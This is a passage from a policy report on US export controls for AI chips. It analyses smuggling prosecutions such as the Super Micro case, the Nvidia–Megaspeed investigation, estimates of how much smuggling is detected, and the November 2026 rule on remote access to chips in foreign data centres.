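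Officials seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, a little under a third of the total. Suppose all of it was chips that Hsu's network had paid for, and the network earned a 50% margin on the $110 million that got through. It would have gained $55 million and lost $50 million, for a small net profit. The real margin is not public, but the example suggests that prison was a bigger threat to Hsu than losing the goods.

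Earthmade Computer, by contrast, sold computer hardware and services under its own name. Its owner, Greg Lui, is charged with smuggling, conspiring to break export controls and conspiring to launder money. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not normally need that many AI servers, so Earthmade's bank had a reason to ask about the payments.

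In the Thailand case, two US citizens and a Hong Kong national allegedly began buying servers from a Californian company in mid-2023 and sending them through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the company is probably Super Micro. If so, Super Micro would be the source of the hardware in two of the six cases.

Exporters did not need a licence to send these servers to Malaysia or Singapore at the time. EconoTimes reports that in one of the Los Angeles cases the papers therefore looked valid when the goods left the United States, and only the later leg to China was visibly unlawful. The BIS rule of November 2026 narrows this gap by extending the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Smugglers who use these countries will have to deceive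 a licensing officer as well as a seller.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns three people who worked with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The company itself is not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

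The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False records given to Super Micro's compliance staff listed Company-1 as the final user.

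Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, which may explain why so many were shipped in those weeks. Prosecutors give no figure for other periods.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

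If the charges are true, the controls failed because senior people could override them. Staff at Applied Materials also overrode a block on shipments, but they did so because they misread the law, whereas the alleged override here was part of a deliberate fraud. Better screening would not have solved this problem unless the compliance team also had the power to refuse a co-founder.

### The misled inspections

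Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If each server cost about $281,000, the average price in one of the Earthmade orders, the 2,107 servers would have been worth roughly $590 million.

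The Commerce Department arranged its own end-use check for December. Shortly before it, Sun and another broker allegedly changed the labels and serial numbers on some of the same replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Inspectors from two different organisations therefore faced the same trick, four months apart. It was possible because the servers were supposedly in storage. An inspector at a working data centre can see whether the machines are running, but an inspector in a warehouse can check little more than the number of boxes and their labels. The buyer also evidently knew about the visit in advance. Storage was a warning sign, since a company that pays hundreds of millions of dollars for AI servers loses money every day they are switched off.

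It is not public whether the display fooled the officials in December. The FBI arrested Liaw and Sun three months later, but the Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first led investigators to Company-1. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether end-use checks catch diversion. If the officials already suspected Company-1, the visit may have added evidence to an existing investigation.

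### Where the case stands

Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports from the court docket that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the March charges. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors want them. Sun is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced in September 2027.

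The plea settles Sun's guilt, but prosecutors still have to prove the case against everyone else. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). The trial was scheduled for November 2026, but the court postponed it to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

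On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the new charges involve more than 1,000 servers.

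Super Micro says the three defendants deceived it too. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stresses that the company is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the alleged conduct broke company policy. The company cut ties with all three, and its independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers and consultants. The investigation had to examine one of the company's founders, Liaw, who started Super Micro with Liang and Liang's wife more than 30 years ago (Fortune, 2026).

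Super Micro had also breached export controls earlier, over Iran (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). The compliance team's holds and audits suggest that the company had built real controls by 2025. Those controls were not enough if, as prosecutors allege, one of the company's most senior people was working against them.

### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

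Taiwan and Singapore have also brought prosecutions. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing the B300, a newer chip than any in the table above. According to EconoTimes, the prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server, that would be about 600 chips.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involves about $390 million of transactions, and the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but deceiving a supplier is a crime under its own law. Fraud laws like this give the United States a way to get help from governments that would not adopt its chip rules, as long as the smuggler has lied to a company in their jurisdiction.

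### Who gets prosecuted

As prosecutors describe them, most of the defendants in the American cases look like professional evaders. Hao Global and Janford fit this type closely, and Hao Global had almost nothing that a fine could take. Earthmade is harder to place because it may have had a legitimate business to lose. Liaw and Chang do not fit any of the three kinds of actor well. They allegedly behaved like professional evaders, but from inside a large, solvent company that may have been careless, incurious or deceived.

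Careless firms are missing from the criminal cases, rightly, because carelessness is not a crime. Sellers who didn't ask questions are missing too, which is more worrying. A North Carolina supplier sold Hao Global its chips, and a Californian company sold the servers in the Thailand case. Either seller may have been fooled by good paperwork, or may have had doubts and not pursued them. A criminal case is a poor way to find out which, because prosecutors would have to prove that the seller acted wilfully.

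Civil enforcement is meant to fill this gap, but none of the six cases has yet produced a public settlement with a company that sold the hardware. The only corporate outcome is Hao Global's guilty plea. This pattern is almost the reverse of the large settlements with banks and exporters, in which the company paid and prosecutors charged no individuals. Self-disclosure and compliance monitors, which the agencies developed in those settlements, have had no visible role in the chip cases.

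The threat of prison, the main deterrent in these cases, applies only to people the United States can arrest. Liaw, Sun, Hsu and Lui were in the country, but Chang was not, and the buyers in China have mostly stayed out of reach.

### How many chips?

The best-known estimate, made by CNAS in 2025, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so CNAS had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of particular deals.

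In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. In September 2026, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered another investigation, which put the trade in the billions of dollars.

These figures are in different units, but the Earthmade indictment allows a rough conversion. Lui allegedly paid $7.6 million for 27 servers. If each held eight chips, he paid about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, the middle CNAS estimate is worth about $4.9 billion a year. The Financial Times figure implies at least $4 billion a year. The two are reasonably close, although both are uncertain and one covers 2024 while the other covers part of 2025.

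The Super Micro charges provide a check on the low end of the range. Servers worth $510 million would contain about 14,500 chips at the Earthmade price, or perhaps 10,000 if most were newer, more expensive models. If the allegation is true, one scheme moved about as many chips in a few weeks as CNAS's lowest estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

The estimates may not describe 2026 well. The looser licensing policy of January 2026, with its ceiling around the H200, covers every chip in the Janford and Hao Global cases. Chinese companies that can now buy these chips lawfully have less reason to buy them from smugglers. Smugglers would then profit more from newer chips such as the B200 and B300, which remain above the ceiling.

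### What share of the trade has been caught?

Dividing the value in the criminal charges by the estimated flow gives a very rough detection rate. Dennis adds the Janford payments, the Hao Global and Earthmade hardware, and the $510 million of Super Micro servers to get $974 million. This total mixes payments received with goods shipped and includes some exports that failed. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the total rises to about $3 billion.

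The table assumes that smugglers moved as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, at $35,000 each. It uses 300,000 chips a year to represent the top of the CNAS range.

| Chips smuggled per year | Value over two years | Share charged, if the total is $974 million | Share charged, if the total is $3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $0.7 billion | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| 140,000 | $9.8 billion | 10% | 30% |
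| 300,000 | $21 billion | 5% | 14% |

The first row is impossible if the charges are broadly true, which is another reason to doubt the lowest estimate. The other rows put the share between 5% and 30%. A 20% chance of being caught would deter a solvent seller facing the maximum fine, and because 20% lies inside this range, the estimate does not settle whether such a seller would be deterred. Deterring a shell company would take a 91% chance, so the estimate clearly implies that a shell company would not be deterred.

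A typical smuggler's chance of being caught is probably lower than the table suggests, because the Super Micro case accounts for most of the charged total. Without it, the total falls to about $464 million, or 5% of the flow in the middle row. Super Micro was also unusually exposed, because it had a public company's records, a compliance team that raised objections and a defendant on the board. A small reseller that moves a few servers at a time leaves much less evidence.

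Delays in bringing charges bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Charges in the Earthmade case came almost two years after the alleged smuggling ended. The Department of Justice also charged the ALX defendants long after their alleged exports began. More cases from 2024 and 2025 will probably appear, raising the detection rate for those years. But a smuggler deciding today whether to accept an order sees only the cases that are already public.

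Agents intercepted part of the hardware in the Janford and Hao Global cases, but most of the value in the charges comes from servers that had allegedly reached China before any arrest. Prosecution does not recover those servers, though it can punish the people who sent them and perhaps deter others.

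## What does the Megaspeed investigation show about policing the seller?

Nvidia designed the chips in all six American cases and, unlike a shell company, has a lot to lose from a penalty. The best evidence of how US officials treat a seller of this size is their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre and cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some of the chips on to China.

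No court has tested that suspicion. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. The new charges in the Super Micro case, announced a week later, mention Megaspeed but not as a defendant.

### Two years of inquiry

The government's fullest account is the U.S. Department of Commerce's short *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 16 November. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, added several dates in a sworn interview with two House committees on 2 December.

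| Date | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Nvidia accepts Megaspeed as a customer | Teter's testimony |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| Late 2024 | US officials ask for records on Megaspeed | Teter's testimony |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview Megaspeed's chief executive | Joint statement |
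| June or October 2025 | Nvidia stops sales to Megaspeed | Disputed |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the BIS agents on the case | Press report |
| After the June check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement, which gives no date |

The departments said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson also gave the Financial Times a June date. But Teter testified that he ordered the block in October and could not recall an earlier one. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that he suggested officials may have taken the June date from press coverage.

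The four months matter because Nvidia knew by June that investigators were interested in Megaspeed. If it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, it acted within weeks of the request for its sales records. If it stopped in October, it acted about five months after the request, in the same month the New York Times published a long investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia's order and shipping records would show which account is right, but they are not public.

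### Why did the case leave Commerce?

The joint statement presents the Justice Department taking the lead as the next step after the June check. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a more troubling account, which the New York Times published on 9 November. Teter told the agents in an August email that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

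YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) adds that after Teter called Kessler, investigators needed Kessler's approval for any contact with Nvidia. Commerce has not disclosed who gave that order. Most of these details come from unnamed officials.

The two accounts are compatible on the main events. The Justice Department would normally take over a case that looked criminal, and it might well ask another agency to stop work that could spoil the evidence. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not identify any error, and they did not mention the August emails or the pause.

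The reported clearance rule is the most worrying part. Investigators who need the agency head's approval to contact a seller will probably contact it less often, and a seller that learns it can appeal to their superiors has less reason to answer them fully. Both Nvidia and Kessler may have had innocent reasons, though. Nvidia had received a request for records, and companies in that position often have a lawyer speak to the agency. Kessler may have wanted to review contacts to prevent another breach of procedure.

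The chairmen of the two House committees suspect a less innocent purpose. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) refers to Nvidia approaching the US government after a Megaspeed executive asked for information about Singapore's investigation of the company. If so, Nvidia was gathering information about an inquiry for its customer. Teter testified that he began talking to Megaspeed and BIS because he understood that senior colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on.

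### "Our customers' customers' customer"

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and insisted that Nvidia had complied with every export control law. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

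The supply-chain argument fits some of the criminal cases well. Hao Global, for example, bought through another supplier, and Nvidia may never have heard of it. The argument fits Megaspeed poorly because Nvidia reviewed the company in 2023, tried to inspect its equipment and had the power to cut it off, even if server makers delivered some of the hardware and Megaspeed's own customers were distant from Nvidia.

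Huang's denial also did not cover everything the law counts as knowledge. In a written statement for the House committees two days earlier, he said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. BIS's definition of knowledge also includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a seller could truthfully deny that belief and still meet the definition.

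According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang could not tell the House committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling. He had not told the board or the government about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, a reported conflict of interest. The chairmen accused him of "willful blindness" toward national security in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). No court or agency has found that Nvidia was wilfully blind in the legal sense.

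It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. Huang told the House committees that Teter had final responsibility, according to the committee chairman quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*. Teter called compliance a "team and companywide effort". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Teter runs Nvidia's lobbying as well as its legal and compliance work. The same executive therefore argued for looser rules on sales to China and decided whether a large customer was too risky to supply.

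### When must a seller ask, and when must it refuse?

A sale to Singapore or Malaysia did not normally need a licence in these years, so whether Nvidia broke the law in selling to Megaspeed depends largely on what it knew. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the export regulations, a seller that sees no warning signs can generally accept what the customer tells it, but a seller that sees one has to investigate. If it cannot find a satisfactory explanation, it should drop the sale, take the matter to BIS or apply for a licence.

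The table applies this guidance to what Nvidia knew or could have found out. The last column is a judgement, not an official finding.

| Warning sign | When Nvidia could see it | What a careful seller would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No revenue and unclear ownership | 2023 | Ask who owned the company and who was paying |
| Orders worth nearly 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a year | 2024 | Check that the customer had buildings and power for the chips |
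| An official request for records | Late 2024 | Repeat the review and inspect what had arrived |
| A much broader request from BIS | May 2025 | Hold new shipments until the inspections were complete |
| Inspectors kept from opening crates | 2025, October by Teter's account | Refuse further sales |

Teter testified that Nvidia's review in 2023 "did not find any red flags", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). A lack of revenue is weak evidence on its own, since a new cloud company has nothing to sell until it buys chips. The evidence becomes much stronger when the company orders billions of dollars' worth of chips, because somebody else must be paying.

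Ownership matters even more, because companies headquartered in China need a licence for these chips wherever they take delivery. If a Chinese parent controlled Megaspeed, the sales to it could have been unlawful even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. A spin-off can have new owners, so this does not prove Chinese control, but it is a reason to ask for documents instead of assurances. The letter also cites reports that the chips passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a sanctioned Chinese company.

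Some of these facts were not hard to find. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* drew on more than 30 interviews and on visits to sites in four countries, where reporters found a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. That is more work than a sales department would do for an ordinary customer, but very little compared with the value of the orders.

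Other facts are hidden from a distant seller. Huang told senators that computers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. During that time, replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case could fool a visitor. Nvidia's staff had not physically checked every chip at Megaspeed, and even a complete check would have shown only where the chips were that day. Teter could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

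Teter compared chips to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers do not know where their products end up. The comparison is fair for a single chip, which Teter said has no built-in tracking. It is much weaker for a customer that buys nearly 2% of a company's main product line, because Toyota would presumably notice a buyer that large.

Accounts of the failed inspection differ. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that "they" did not want it to look at all the boxes. According to Teter, Megaspeed said that Malaysian authorities were conducting their own inspection and that Nvidia's team could not open crates. A genuine official hold would be much less suspicious than a refusal by the customer. Teter blocked Megaspeed, as the guidance would recommend when a seller cannot resolve its doubts. But Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block, and another supplier could have kept selling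 to Megaspeed without knowing of it.

### Should the government have warned Nvidia?

BIS can remove doubt about what a seller knows by sending it an "is informed" letter stating that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Applied Materials received one about SMIC. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, which was not on the Entity List either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, according to Gioino.

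Officials may at first have had a good reason to wait, because a letter or a listing would have warned Megaspeed, which could then have moved the chips or destroyed records. But secrecy was a weak reason for delay once investigators had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June. A letter would then have ensured that Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed stopped, whether or not Nvidia had already blocked the company on its own.

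Waiting also weakens any later case against the seller. Nvidia can argue that if the government, with its investigators and intelligence, did not think the evidence was strong enough for a letter, a private company was unlikely to have known more. BIS could answer that Nvidia had facts about payment and delivery that officials lacked, but it would have to prove that.

Other companies reacted to the suspicion without waiting for charges. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported in April that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had replaced Megaspeed at its Malaysian computing hub. Bridge was seeking a loan of at least $5 billion at the time. A landlord that depends on banks has good reason to drop a suspect tenant, just as Turkish banks dropped Russian clients. But Bridge acted after US suspicions became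 public, and by then Megaspeed had its chips.

### Licensed sales to companies linked to China's military

The government was approving chip sales to China while investigators looked for smuggled chips. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that companies with ties to China's military had bought 879,000 or more of Nvidia's powerful AI chips with Commerce's approval (Appel 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). That is more than six times CNAS's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

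The committee's figure of 879,000 chips conflicts with Teter's testimony. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia shipped relatively few H200s to China before shipments stopped. The committee may have counted chips that BIS approved but Nvidia never delivered, or included other models. Until someone publishes the licences and shipping records, the figure is better treated as the committee's claim than as a count of chips in China.

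A link to the military also does not show that it used the chips. Teter said he had long seen reports that China's military wanted them but little evidence that it used them at scale. But nobody at Nvidia was in a good position to know. Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the H200s had gone, and he had started none himself. He could not recall whether the licences required such checks.

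Nvidia also helped write the conditions. Kessler wanted one set of licence terms. Teter sent a draft to prospective Chinese buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and passed their changes back to the government. One reported Nvidia proposal would have applied certain customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold but argued that closer checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms.

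There is a sensible case for consulting buyers, because if no buyer will accept a licence condition, there will be no licensed sales and smugglers will meet the demand. BIS can also revoke a licence. But without inspections, officials would depend on the buyer's word as much as they did with Megaspeed, and the buyer is now in China, where US officials have much less access.

### What discretion does to the threat of a penalty

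A seller that doubts officials would impose a penalty will expect a lower chance of punishment. Suppose investigators could prove a case against 10% of the sellers whose chips are diverted. If sellers think officials would pursue a well-connected company only half the time, the chance of a penalty falls to 5%. With a fine of twice the shipment's value, a 10% chance deters sales with a profit margin below about 22%, while a 5% chance deters only those below about 11%.

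Sellers have reason to doubt that officials would impose a large fine on Nvidia. If $2 billion of sales to Megaspeed proved unlawful, the statutory maximum would be $4 billion, more than 13 times what Seagate paid. A penalty that large would hurt investors, and President Trump has shown that he cares about them. After Nvidia removed Huang as chief executive in November 2026, Trump helped him return and acknowledged that he stepped in partly because the stock market was falling.

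The government also expects to profit from the trade it polices, through a 25% import tariff on H200s bound for China. On $1 billion of sales, the tariff would raise $250 million, about as much as the Applied Materials penalty. The money goes to the Treasury, not BIS, and few H200s seem to have shipped so far. Still, a threat to withdraw Nvidia's licences is less believable when the White House wants the sales.

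Political donations add to the doubt. Huang told senators about $25 million given towards Trump's White House ballroom. A Senate subcommittee found that Nvidia committed $5 million in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Five weeks after the second payment, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that this "bears every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme". The timing alone cannot prove that, and Huang had a commercial argument that selling the H200 would help Nvidia compete with Huawei.

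Kessler's position shows how much discretion one official can hold. Kessler negotiated licence terms with Teter, was the official Teter cited when contacting the investigators, and would make BIS's final decision if Nvidia contested a civil charge. No public evidence shows that Kessler favoured Nvidia, and the reported reply to the agents suggests the opposite. But a smaller chip seller, which could not call the Under Secretary, may reasonably conclude that the rules are stricter for companies like itself.

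OFAC's fines on well-known firms are larger on average, which gives some reason to doubt that prominence protects a company. But political influence would mainly work by keeping an agency from bringing a case at all, and average fines don't capture that.

More disclosure would make it easier to tell caution from favouritism. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, has ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter sent since January 2025. Lutnick is due to testify before the committee on 17 December. BIS could also log contacts between senior officials and companies under investigation, and record its reasons for pausing a case.

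## Can cloud access be policed as banks were?

Customers can use chips in a foreign data centre over a network without taking possession of them, so a chip's location does not show who is using it. For nearly 18 years US officials did not count this remote access as an export. Since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Data centre operators now have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, as banks have had to do for decades.

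### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls apply to items, such as machines, software and technical drawings. A cloud customer sends data and instructions and receives results, while the chip stays with the operator. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity this way fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS treated software similarly, allowing foreigners to use a program on a US server as long as they could not download it.

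The distinction is harder to defend for AI, because a company that rents chips to train a model ends up with the model whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor. But renting still leaves the US more control than smuggling does, because an operator can close an account at once, whereas nobody can switch off a server that has reached China.

### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

The case from Norway is the clearest because company filings reveal it. Nscale, a British cloud company, gave a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that this customer supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance.

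Other cases rest on press reports. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using a large part of roughly 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through Datasection, a Japanese company. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

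The Journal also described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives full of training data and used about 300 rented servers there. Their employer had reportedly first rented through a Singapore subsidiary. It then set up a Malaysian company with local directors.

Alibaba's case is less clear. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If Alibaba only rented computing time, the 2009 opinion covered it. If Speedmatrix held the chips as a front for Alibaba, the supplier may have needed a licence all along, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether anyone later re-exported the chips unlawfully.

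### Attempts before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own servers. Commerce had not finalised the proposal when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order that the reporting requirement was based on.

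The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export control statute to remote access that poses a serious security risk. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but BIS acted in November without waiting for it to become law. By then, lawmakers were pushing to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*).

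BIS also used licence conditions to restrict remote access. Under its January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200, a licensed buyer that rents out the chips faces restrictions on serving remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, including users whose ultimate parent company is in one of those countries. These conditions bind only buyers who need a licence, and a data centre in Singapore normally did not need one.

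### The rule of November 2026

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to BIS (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. But the Treasury has more experience than any other department in making companies screen their customers.

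BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips rather than declaring cloud computing an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

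"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If linked sites were not counted together, an operator could serve one customer from three buildings and stay under the limit in each.

The control also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Thai operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve local hospitals and a year later rents them all to a Shanghai company. The operator needs a licence for the switch, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule either, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for products with a small share of US content.

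Data centres that were already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, is exempt if the operator files reports.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

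### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

TPP is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 calculates at the same speed, which is consistent with BIS (2026) naming it as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP.

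The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At roughly $35,000 per chip, the price implied by the Earthmade indictment, they would cost about $27 million. The B200, at about 36,000 TPP, reaches the threshold with 334 chips.

The table applies this to the reported cases. It assumes 36,000 TPP for every Blackwell chip and eight H100s in each of the Malaysian servers.

| Customer | Location | Reported hardware | Multiple of the threshold |
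| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | 300 servers | About 3 |
| ByteDance | Norway | Over 2,000 B200 chips | At least 6 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 7 |
| Tencent | Japan | Part of 15,000 Blackwell chips | Up to 45 |

All four are well above the limit, so it is low enough to catch the known cases. But the limit applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time, not to how much computing the customer does. If a data centre's only Chinese customer rents 700 H100s for a year, it gets about 6.1 million chip-hours without triggering the rule. If it rents 5,000 for a week instead, it gets only 840,000 chip-hours, but the operator needs a licence.

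### How banks came to check their customers

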